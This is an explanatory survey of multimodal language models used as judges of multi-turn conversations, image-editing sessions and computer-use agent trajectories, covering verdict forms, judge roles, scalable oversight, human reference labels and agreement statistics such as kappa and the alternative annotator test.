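# Multimodal language models as judges of multi-turn tasks

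## What model judges are asked to do

A multimodal language model (here, a multimodal model) is a large language model that takes images as well as text as input. Given a photograph and a question about it, for example, it answers in words. A model judge is a multimodal model that receives output from a person or another AI system, along with the original request, and scores that output, compares it with an alternative or checks it for mistakes. Researchers often use an existing model without changing it, giving it the material to judge and a prompt that describes the job and the scale. Others train a model specifically for judging, although Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, observe that most such judges learn a single type of task and generalize poorly to others.

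Multi-turn tasks run over several exchanges or actions, and later steps depend on earlier ones, so a fault in step ten may have started in step two. By contrast, a judge that grades one caption against one picture needs only those two items.

### Three kinds of record

In a conversation that mixes text and images, both the user and the assistant can send either kind of content. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of human preferences over such conversations, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to draw a vase, looks at the result, and then asks for the vase to be moved or restyled so that it stands out more. The second request makes sense only alongside the first picture, and the user may not have thought of it before seeing that picture.

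In multi-turn image editing, the user supplies a picture and an instruction, the system returns an edited picture, and the next instruction starts from that result. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has test sequences of up to eight requests. Some requests need only the latest picture, while others depend on the history, as when an early instruction sets a condition that must hold for the rest of the session, or a later one refers back to an object with a pronoun. A judge prompt printed in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) tells the judge to decide whether the last edit made the requested change and whether everything else stayed as it should. To decide whether the change was made, the judge has to compare the last picture with the one immediately before it, because a red hat in the last picture, for example, may have been there before the edit.

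The third kind of record is the trajectory of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by clicking, typing and scrolling on a computer or phone. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as an alternating sequence of screenshots (s) and actions (a), written (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …). One of the paper's sample goals is to book the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on a given day. Filling in a form may take a handful of steps, while a longer job may take hundreds. The last screenshot often doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a phone recording that two of three judges passed. The agent picked a park and gave an answer that read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park.

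### Forms of verdict

The simplest verdict is a score. In Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues' *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), one model describes a target picture to an image generator over up to ten turns, and judges rate the likeness from 0 (completely different) to 10 (indistinguishable). The same judges also make a pairwise choice between the first and last drawings, saying which is closer to the target. *MJ1* (2026) defines pairwise judging more generally as receiving a prompt and two candidate responses, any of which may contain both text and images, and deciding which response better fulfils the prompt. In a ranking, the judge orders a whole batch of responses from best to worst.

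Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pairwise comparison scales poorly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Separate scores avoid this problem, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

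Judges of agents usually give a verdict of pass or fail, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), human annotators read the actions and screenshots and mark each rubric item as pass or fail, and a model judge can do the same. Rosset and colleagues argue for separate process and outcome results. Their process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available, counting only criteria that apply. If a task asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones when organic are sold out, only one of those two criteria counts. Their outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login page can earn a full process score and still fail on outcome. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) uses three questions for each trajectory: whether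 the agent succeeded, whether it caused unintended side effects, and whether it repeated actions needlessly.

A judge can give any of these verdicts on one exchange (a turn-level judgement) or on the whole record (a conversation-level judgement). Raters for *InterMT* scored each turn on qualities such as the match between text and picture, then scored the whole conversation on others, such as a consistent style. The two levels of judgement can differ, since each turn may look plausible while the assistant drifts away from what the user asked for at the start.

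The level also determines what the judge needs to see. In *MTEdit*, the judge receives the images from before and after a self-contained edit, along with the current instruction. To check that the rest of the image has been preserved, it receives the original image and all instructions so far. When earlier instructions still apply, it receives the full record.

Researchers disagree about how an early failure should affect later scores. In *MTEdit*, a score below 6 out of 10 at any turn sets all later instruction and consistency scores to zero, because those edits build on a wrong state. Rosset and colleagues instead design their rubrics to penalize an early mistake only once, rather than on every criterion that follows. Both rules are defensible. The first measures how long the work stays correct and the second measures how well the agent handled each part, so the same trajectory can get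 very different scores.

### The first measurements, 2023 and 2024

The practice began with text. Zheng and colleagues, who called it "LLM-as-a-judge", wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 and a human rater picked the same winner 85% of the time, while two human raters did so 81% of the time on the first turn and 82% on the second. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with people dropped to 66%, compared with 63% between people on the first turn and 67% on the second.

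The often repeated claim that a model judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other comes from this result, which was about short text answers. One finding from the second turn still matters for longer records. When the researchers put the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the earlier answer that a follow-up referred to. Showing both complete conversations in one prompt largely removed the problem.

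A year later Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the comparison with images. They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs, had multimodal models respond, and tested eleven models as judges against labels by six of the authors. The best judge was GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It picked the same winner as the human labels in 77% of response pairs when ties were excluded and 64% when they were allowed. Its scores on a five-point scale had a correlation of only 0.49 with human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The average distance between its rankings and the human rankings was 0.36, where 0 means the same order.

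Those three measures are different, so they cannot establish that GPT-4V was better at one form than another. Human annotators provided a basis for comparison by reviewing its judgements on ten of the datasets. They accepted 79% of its pairwise choices, 70% of its scores and 62% of its rankings. Some weaker judges had a more basic problem with scoring. Google's Gemini, for example, gave most responses about 4 out of 5 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2.

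The judges in both studies are now several model generations old, and the 2024 items were single exchanges, so no turn depended on an earlier one. The gap between comparing and scoring has partly persisted. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 multimodal models as judges of agent trajectories and found that they ranked successful runs by quality better than they assigned the right grade.

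Model judges can still disagree when asked to make a pairwise choice. In *The Image Reconstruction Game*, the 0–10 scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.76, but the two models agreed on only 62% of the forced choices between first and last drawing, when chance would give about 50%. These figures measure agreement between the models, not with people. The low agreement on forced choices is probably because two drawings from one session can be close in quality. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in text, where GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the performance gap between the two chatbots widened.

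### Roles, and what an error costs in each

The most ambitious use of a model judge is to replace the human rater, leaving the judge's verdict as the only one recorded. Sun and colleagues explain that this is appealing for agents because hand-written checking programs cover only a few curated tasks and human annotators cannot keep up with the number of runs.

A judge can also screen items first and leave the decision to people. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used this arrangement on text logs of 1,794 coding-agent trajectories with more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and attached evidence. Two people then reviewed each complete trajectory, checked the evidence and decided every label. Showing people only the items that the judge flags takes less human work but relies much more on the judge.

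When a model gives a second opinion, the person decides before seeing the model's view. Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Rosset and colleagues showed raters a model's reasons for its judgements of trajectories. The raters then changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure, after the model had pointed to a fault they had missed. Neither experiment fully separates raters who recognised a real mistake from raters who deferred to a confident explanation. Mere deference is a less likely explanation of the second result, though, because the changes went almost entirely in one direction and each was tied to a specific fault.

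When human raters disagree, it is still mostly other people who resolve the disagreement. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* relied on a third annotator, and Sun and colleagues had two senior reviewers examine the trajectory together. A model judge could do this instead. A related method, judge moderation, uses a model trained on human preferences to predict or adjudicate human judgements. *InterMT* tried prediction on later turns of a conversation.

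The last role is to supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. If a model judge assigns the rewards, its verdicts influence how the agent behaves after training.

Errors do the most harm when a judge's verdicts are used to train an agent. Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same trajectories, with some randomness in its output, and 6–9% of the verdicts flipped. Over 1,000 runs, about 60 to 90 verdicts would change, but the agent's measured success rate would hardly move if about as many flipped in each direction. In training, these errors don't cancel out, because each run's label is used separately and every wrong label rewards or penalises the wrong behaviour. Errors that lean one way are worse still, because they also distort the benchmark.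 A judge that tends to pass failed runs inflates the measured success rate and, in training, rewards the agent for work that only looks finished.

In the other roles, the harm from a judge's error depends on whether a person still reviews the item. Two reviewers who read the whole record can correct a bad draft label, but nobody will catch the error if the judge has filtered the item out of the human queue. A second opinion from the judge is comparatively safe as long as the rater checks the reason given.

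A judge that settles disagreements between human raters sees few items, but they are the hardest ones. Sun and colleagues built a difficult subset of 284 trajectories, mostly ones their annotators had disagreed on, and deliberately included more failures. The best judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full set to 69.7% on this subset. A judge that could acceptably replace an average rater may therefore be poor at settling disagreements.

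### Scalable oversight and the strain on human raters

Model judges are used partly to reduce cost and partly because people may not be able to check the work properly themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check well unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early source of the term, focuses mainly on the fact that people can evaluate only a small fraction of a system's decisions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasises that the systems being supervised may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. In that paper, supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, all of which a model judge can produce. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour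 being evaluated as difficulties.

Long visual records combine the two, even when the task is ordinary. People take a long time to judge them. Sun and colleagues had three annotators read every screenshot, action and written thought in each trajectory, some of which ran to 100 steps. Labelling and review took roughly 800 human hours for a final set of 1,019 trajectories, or about 47 minutes each. Training an agent can require millions of verdicts. The 850 trajectories in *AgentHorizon* (2026) come with 166 hours of screen recording, so one person would need about a month of full-time work to watch them all once at normal speed, before labelling any.

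Attention is the other limit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists fading attention, time pressure and lack of interest among the ordinary causes of rater error. Trajectories make all three more likely, because they can contain dozens of nearly identical screens, and the decisive detail may be visible in only one. How much this matters depends on the question. People can do well on the overall verdict. When pairs of annotators in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* judged whether an agent had fully completed its task, they agreed on 89% to 99% of trajectories, depending on the agent.

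Finding where a run went wrong is much harder. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science searched long agent records, not specifically visual ones, for the step that caused the failure. They had summaries of the agent's activity, written by a language model, to help them navigate the records. Even with this help, two annotators named the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

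## Building the human reference and measuring agreement

Researchers measure a model judge against a human reference, a set of items that people have labelled. If a label is wrong, the judge loses credit for a correct verdict or gains credit for making the same mistake.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built a human reference. Their benchmark tests agents that receive photographs, charts and screenshots from a simulated user over several rounds and use software tools to act on them, for example to fill a shopping cart. One model judge decides whether the agent completed the task, and another decides whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. To check the judges, the team sampled 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agent set-ups, and had people label them.

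### Raters, guidelines and practice items

Raters must be able to see what is wrong with an item. To rate the agent's work, Ma and colleagues used three people experienced in building tool-calling agents. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend experts where possible and otherwise highly trained crowdworkers (people hired online for short paid jobs). They ask for at least three raters, because two provide no consensus to compare a model with.

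Experts and crowdworkers should stay in separate groups whenever the verdict depends on knowledge the crowd lacks, such as whether a spreadsheet formula is right. In a mixed pool, the larger group decides the majority label. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated a pool of raters split into two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test of whether it could replace a rater, while a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated. So if three experts join twenty crowdworkers, a judge that copies the crowd's mistakes will look better than one that agrees with the experts. Pooling makes more sense for questions of ordinary taste, provided experts and crowdworkers agree with each other about as much as they agree among themselves.

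The guidelines have to define each quality that raters score. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of 284 papers in which people evaluated long generated texts, found that the qualities scored varied widely between studies. Some criteria need more explanation than others. In Jang, Woodside and colleagues' *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, a model judge and human raters always agreed on the 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but disagreed 15% of the time on criteria about whether it had reported the right answer.

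Good guidelines also settle borderline cases in advance. Ma and colleagues instructed raters to pass a simulated user who sounded slightly unnatural, or who ended the conversation early after noticing an apparent mistake by the agent. They gave raters the same information as the judge, including its prompt, the completion criteria and a list of changes to the app databases. Otherwise a disagreement might only reflect a difference in information. The raters did not see the judge's verdicts.

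Before the real labelling starts, all raters label the same small batch of practice items and compare their answers. Researchers then rewrite any rule that two raters read differently. The practice items should not count towards the final results, because the raters have already discussed them.

### Repeated labels, disputes and the test set

Several people should label each item independently. Ma and colleagues had all three raters judge the agent's work in all 100 trajectories, then took the majority verdict. They had only one rater judge the plausibility of the simulated user.

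A majority vote is quick, but it can discard a correct observation, as when only one of three raters notices a wrong date in a single screenshot from a long trajectory. A discussion or a senior reviewer can recover such details. Researchers should still keep the original labels, since agreement reached after discussion is weak evidence of how clear the task was. They should also keep disputed items in the test set. Removing them leaves the easier cases and makes the judge look better, as the 20-point drop on Sun and colleagues' difficult subset suggests.

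Researchers usually revise a judge's prompt several times, and each revision fits the prompt more closely to the items they are looking at. They therefore set aside part of the labelled data and use it only after the prompt is final. In a multi-turn task, all the turns of a session have to go on the same side of the split. If turn three is in the data used to revise the prompt and turn four is in the test set, the researchers have already seen most of the test item.

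Omar and colleagues show how much the choice of prompt can matter. They tested 201 combinations of judge and dataset, using up to five prompting methods. With the best single method, 83 combinations passed, while 95 passed with at least one method. Some of the extra 12 may be due to luck, because the same items were used to pick the method and report the result.

### How rater disagreement limits a judge's score

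Suppose each rater gives the true verdict 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Two raters will agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect judge would agree with one rater only 90% of the time, because it would disagree whenever the rater was wrong. It would agree with the majority verdict of three such raters 97.2% of the time.

A judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the raters agree with each other. A judge can exceed that rate, as the perfect judge in this example exceeds the 82% agreement between two people. But once a judge's score nears the limit set by errors in the labels, we can no longer tell from the reference whether the judge or the rater is wrong when they disagree.

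The judge and the raters also have to be compared on the same measure. In Ma and colleagues' study, the main judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the majority label on 86% of trajectories, while pairs of raters agreed with each other on 89% on average. The pairwise figures imply that the raters split two to one on 16 of the 100 trajectories, so the average rater matched the majority on about 95%. That 95% is inflated because each rater's own vote helped to form the majority. A fair comparison has to leave that vote out, as the alternative annotator test described below does.

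### Measures for pass-or-fail verdicts

A hypothetical example shows what the common measures capture. An agent succeeds in 220 of 1,000 sessions, and the judge passes 95% of the successes and 40% of the failures.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session succeeded | 209 (a) | 11 (b) | 220 |
| Session failed | 312 (c) | 468 (d) | 780 |
| Total | 521 | 479 | 1,000 (n) |

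Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (pₒ) | (a + d) / n | 677 / 1,000 = 67.7% |
| False pass rate | c / (c + d) | 312 / 780 = 40% |
| Missed success rate | b / (a + b) | 11 / 220 = 5% |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | about 0.37 |

Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement, here 0.677, for the agreement expected by chance, pₑ. The judge passes 52.1% of sessions, and the true success rate is 22%. If the judge's verdicts were independent of the true outcomes, both would be "pass" in 0.521 × 0.22 = 0.1146 of sessions and both would be "fail" in 0.479 × 0.78 = 0.3736, so pₑ is the sum, 0.4882. Kappa is then (0.677 − 0.4882) / (1 − 0.4882), or about 0.37, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

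The judge's pass rate is 52%, but the true success rate is 22%. It correctly passes nearly every successful session, but 312 of its 521 passes (60%) are wrong. Percent agreement does not reveal this problem. A useless judge that marked every session as a failure would agree with the truth 78% of the time, more than this judge does, though its kappa would be 0.

Agreement also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If 780 of the 1,000 sessions had succeeded, a judge with the same two error rates would have scored 87.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.60. A validation study should therefore report the false pass rate and the missed success rate separately. Researchers who know both can also estimate the true success rate from the judge's verdicts.

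Judges that agree with humans at similar rates can make opposite errors. In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.71, and the largest Qwen 3.5 model had 87% and 0.74. Claude passed only 2 of the 56 failed trajectories (4%) but rejected 12 of the 44 successful ones (27%). Qwen passed 18% of the failed trajectories and rejected 7% of the successful ones. Humans judged 44% of the trajectories successful, compared with 34% for Claude and 51% for Qwen. The team chose Claude because they preferred understating an agent's success to overstating it.

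Their judge of the simulated user shows how lopsided labels inflate agreement. It matched the human label in 77% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.14. The rater had passed 90 of the 100 simulated users, so a judge that passed everyone would have reached 90% agreement. The actual judge caught four of the ten failures.

Researchers sometimes blame a low kappa too readily on lopsided labels. Jang and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 89% of whole tasks (kappa 0.77) and 86% of individual rubric criteria (kappa 0.69). They attribute the lower kappa to the fact that 67% of the criteria were satisfied, which raises chance agreement. But chance agreement is about 0.56 for the criteria and a little over 0.5 for the tasks, which explains only part of the gap. Most of it comes from the judge agreeing with people less often on the criteria.

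### Measures for scores on a scale

For numerical scores, researchers often use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If x is the human score, y the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Correlation ranges from −1 to 1. A judge that always scores one point above the human has a correlation of 1, even though the two never give the same score. When scores bunch at the top of the scale, the judge and the human can give the same score on most items and still have a low correlation. The table below shows two invented sets of ten items, scored from 1 to 5.

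| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched set: human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Bunched set: judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Spread set: human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Spread set: judge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In both sets the judge gives exactly the human score on eight items and is one point off on the other two. The correlation is −0.11 for the bunched scores and 0.95 for the spread ones. The bunched scores barely vary, so two small misses are enough to bring the correlation close to zero, and the low figure doesn't prove that the judge is bad. The bunched set also contains too little poor work for the 80% agreement to show that the judge can recognise it. Researchers need to add more weak items to find out.

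Comparing average scores is an even weaker test of agreement. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks*, Shih, Wu and Chen (2026) had three people and a judge score three models' answers to 280 text, audio, image and video questions. They report strong alignment, mainly because the average scores were close and usually put the models in the same order. But if a person gives two answers a 1 and a 5 and the judge gives them a 5 and a 1, both average 3. Matching averages may be enough for ranking systems, but they don't show that the judge can be trusted on a single item.

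### How many items a validation needs

In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to filter automatically generated trajectories for training desktop agents. They then sampled 100 trajectories and asked people to decide, without seeing the judge's verdict, whether each had succeeded. The judge was right on 87. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result, is 79.0% to 92.2%.

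The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. With 400 trajectories and the same accuracy, the margin would be about 3 points either way.

The meaning of the 87% depends on how the researchers chose the sample. Wei and colleagues drew it after the judge had filtered the trajectories, apparently from those it had passed. If so, 87% is the share of passes that were correct, and the same measure would be 40% in the 1,000-session example. Of the 1,777 trajectories the team kept for training, about 140 to 370 may not have succeeded, although the researchers describe most of the disagreements as minor, borderline cases. A sample of passed trajectories cannot be used to estimate how many good ones the judge rejected.

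Error rates are less certain than overall agreement, because each is calculated from only part of the sample. In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a false pass rate of 2 out of 56, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 12%. Their judge of simulated users passed six of ten failures, and the interval for that rate is about 31% to 83%. A researcher who is mainly concerned about false passes therefore needs a sample with many failures.

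Differences between small groups can also look meaningful when they may be noise. Jang and colleagues divided 128 trajectories among four raters, and the judge's kappa ranged from 0.64 with one rater to 0.92 with another. The raters' shares add up to 128, so each trajectory had a single rater, and we cannot tell whether a lower kappa reflects a stricter rater or a harder batch. When the team tested the same judge on two other agents, with 32 trajectories each, kappa fell to 0.49 and 0.60. They attribute the drop partly to the small samples and the lack of the rater calibration used for the first set. The judge may also be worse at assessing those agents.

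Turns in the same session tend to share the same difficulties, so a hundred conversations of eight turns provide less information than 800 unrelated exchanges. A confidence interval that treats every turn as independent will be too narrow, so researchers should resample or count whole sessions.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

None of these measures has a threshold for when a model is good enough to replace a human rater. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer. It compares the model with each human rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard.

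Suppose raters A, B and C have labelled the same 100 items. The test first sets A aside and, for each item, measures how well the model's label and A's label each match those of B and C. For categories such as pass and fail, the match is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is based on the distance from their scores. The model wins the item if it matches better than A, and a tie counts as a win for both.

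Imagine that the model does at least as well as A on 85 items, and A does at least as well as the model on 90. The model is slightly behind, by 0.05 when expressed as a proportion. The test nevertheless allows for the fact that a model is cheaper, through a margin called ε (epsilon). Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A t-test then checks whether the model's shortfall is reliably smaller than the margin:

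t = (shortfall − ε) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, about 0.5 here. With the expert margin, t is −3.0, strong evidence that the shortfall is within the limit. With the crowdworker margin, t is −1.0, which is not enough.

The test repeats this for B and C and corrects for making several comparisons. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters. About 50 to 100 items are usually enough, according to Calderon and colleagues. As the example shows, passing does not mean the model is better than a person, and the result can depend on a margin the researcher chooses.

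Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, two of which involved images. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some way of prompting. On skin-lesion photographs, the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features such as asymmetry, so an overall pass could hide a serious weakness. With basic prompts, no model passed on data from MT-Bench, but this sample had only 120 items and about two raters for each, so it doesn't overturn Zheng and colleagues' result for GPT-4.

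The original test requires the same raters to label all the items, which is often impractical when each item is a long recording. Omar and colleagues' version removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how agreement among the three changes. By default, a model passes if there is reliable evidence that disagreement grows by less than 10%. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of the 201 combinations. Results varied widely by dataset. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none did when scoring how well captions matched photographs.

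Both tests treat agreement among raters as the standard, so they cannot detect a mistake that the raters and the model share. Their results also mean little when people barely agree. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random answers can pass once human agreement falls below 0.1 on a scale similar to kappa, and they recommend a minimum of 0.2. Human agreement was 0.12 in their two datasets of preferences between generated images and 0.04 in the one for generated videos.

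A model that passes against the whole pool of raters can also match some of them poorly. Four models passed on a set of conversations rated for safety, but three of them failed when Omar and colleagues tested them against the Latinx raters alone.

The tests also don't separate false passes from missed successes. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, experts gave summaries 5 out of 5 for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small model, was the only one to pass the test for consistency, largely because it gave 5s about as often as the experts did. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases. A judge of agents that approves nearly everything could pass in the same way if most of the sampled runs had succeeded. Neither team tried its test on agent trajectories, where people and models can easily overlook the same screenshot.

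## Judging conversations that mix text and images

Most of the evidence about model judges on conversations that mix text and images comes from one project, *InterMT*, which Chen and colleagues at Peking University presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. They had people score single turns and whole conversations, tested how well existing models could reproduce the scores, and then trained their own judge. They note that earlier multi-turn benchmarks with images, such as ConvBench, mainly test whether a model understands pictures. A judge has more to check when the assistant also produces pictures.

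### Conversations without a human user

No human user took part in the InterMT conversations. The team collected about 100,000 examples that pair text with images. About 72% came from public datasets and 23% from websites such as WikiHow and Pinterest, and researchers wrote the rest. GPT-4o helped select and rewrite the prompts most likely to lead to follow-up questions, such as vague requests or tasks that needed several steps. This left 15,604 opening questions, which the team calls seed questions.

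From there, AI agents played both the user and the assistant. In each round, several models proposed ten follow-up questions, and a filter kept one to three that were well formed and not too alike. Models then proposed at least ten answers to each question. Two to four were kept, and each started a new branch. With two questions and three answers per round, one seed question grows into 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 conversations after three rounds. Pruning left about 52,600 conversations averaging 5.3 images each, and 42% of them had at least five turns.

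The models that wrote the answers ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. Because they could not produce text and pictures together, they wrote a placeholder with a caption where a picture should go. GPT-4o then decided whether to fill it using an image generator, an editing tool or a web search. If there were several candidate pictures, a formula ranked them. Visual quality, such as sharpness and contrast, counted for 70% of the score and match with the caption for 30%, so a sharp, colourful picture could beat a duller one that fitted the text better.

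The preferences in the dataset come from human raters, but the conversations don't come from users with real needs, so the raters had to judge whether an imaginary user would have been satisfied. An actual user might have given up after the second bad picture, or cared about a detail that neither the agents nor the raters thought of.

### Nine qualities on a four-point scale

Raters scored each turn on how well the text matched the picture, the picture's visual quality, coherence with earlier turns, and the quality of the text. They scored the whole conversation on five more qualities. Context awareness is whether the assistant remembered and used what came before. Helpfulness and completeness is whether the user ended up with everything they asked for. Crucial step recognition is whether the assistant carried out the steps the task depended on, in a sensible order. The other two are the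 match between text and pictures throughout the conversation, and consistency of style.

Each score on the 0 to 3 scale has a written description. For context awareness, 0 means the assistant ignored or contradicted the conversation history, 1 means it remembered part of it, 2 means it made only minor errors, and 3 means it made none. The guidelines also include examples. In one, a user uploads a cake design and asks for help improving it, and an assistant that recommends frosting without showing a new picture loses points. In another, an assistant teaching someone to draw a cat should start with the outline, and fails if it asks for colour first.

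Raters scored style consistency as −1 if the task called for pictures and the assistant produced none. If only one turn had a picture, they automatically gave the top score of 3 because there was nothing to compare the picture with, so some top scores carry no information about style.

Thirty full-time crowdworkers with experience of labelling text and images scored each turn and chose the better of two turns, then did the same for whole conversations. A quality control team reviewed the labels and sent inconsistent ones back to be redone. The researchers also checked a sample, but its size is unclear because the preprint by Chen and colleagues says their team audited 20% of the data, while the conference version says that experts and the authors verified 5–10%.

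Raters agreed with each other between 80.6% and 86.3% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging. Agreement averaged about 85% for the four turn-level qualities and 82% for the five conversation-level ones, so people found whole conversations only slightly harder to judge. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If the researchers calculated them after the inconsistent labels were sent back, they also overstate how clear the task was.

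The researchers also measured agreement on three of the qualities when raters had to write an explanation, a critique and a suggested improvement. Agreement rose from 83.7% to 88.3% on crucial steps, from 82.8% to 87.2% on the match between text and picture in a turn, and from 84.1% to 85.8% on visual quality. Chen and colleagues report gains of 5 to 10 points, but the gains in their figures are 1.7 to 4.6 points.

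Human scores for visual quality and for the match between text and picture were also closely related, with a correlation as high as 0.81. The researchers take this to mean that people need to see a picture clearly before they can compare it with the text. It could also be a halo effect, in which raters judge the content of an attractive picture more leniently. If so, a judge that checked the content strictly would be marked down for disagreeing with them.

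The guidelines let raters withdraw items they felt unable to grade, listing creative writing with no objective standard and questions about programming, finance or physics beyond their knowledge. Excluding such items is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes the conversations most relevant to scalable oversight.

### Six models against the human scores

The team built a test, InterMT-Bench, from the human labels and gave it to six models in use in early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All six are now several generations old, so the results are a historical baseline. Each judge received the conversation and the raters' guidelines and scored everything twice, once giving only scores and once giving a reason with each score, for twelve set-ups in total.

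The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the human scores. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.24 when averaged over the four turn-level qualities, and between 0.09 and 0.19 for whole conversations. GPT-4o had the highest turn-level average, but how good a judge it appears to be can vary greatly with the measure used.

| Quality | Agreement between people | GPT-4o gave the human score | GPT-4o's correlation with human scores |
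|---|---|---|---|
| **Single turn** | | | |
| Text matches picture | 82.8% | 40.0% | 0.29 |
| Visual quality | 84.1% | 55.8% | 0.13 |
| Contextual coherence | 85.9% | 79.1% | 0.28 |
| Text quality | 86.3% | 80.7% | 0.27 |
| **Whole conversation** | | | |
| Context awareness | 82.1% | 71.0% | 0.25 |
| Helpfulness and completeness | 81.4% | 57.7% | 0.17 |
| Crucial step recognition | 83.7% | 62.5% | 0.14 |
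| Text matches pictures throughout | 80.6% | 5.2% | 0.14 |
| Style consistency | 83.2% | 68.1% | 0.07 |

On contextual coherence, GPT-4o gave the same score as people 79% of the time, within 7 points of the agreement between people, but the correlation was only 0.28. As with the bunched scores in the previous section, this can happen when most turns get the same score. For example, if a rater gave 82 of 100 turns a 3 and the other 18 a 2, a judge could reach 79% agreement and a correlation of 0.27 while missing 11 of the 18 weaker turns.

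Chen and colleagues suspect that the models were guessing common scores without noticing the differences that people saw. The style results fit this. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each matched the human style score in 68.1% of conversations, with and without reasons, and their correlations were all between 0.05 and 0.07. The simplest explanation for the four identical percentages is that each set-up gave nearly every conversation the same score.

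The 5.2% in the table, by contrast, is oddly low. On a four-point scale, random scores would match people's about 25% of the time, so GPT-4o must have systematically given different scores from theirs. Ten of the other eleven set-ups also did worse than random guessing on this quality, with agreement between 6% and 21%. The models may have applied the criterion differently from the raters, for instance by taking off a point for small mismatches that people ignored. But a constant difference like that would not lower the correlation, which was also poor.

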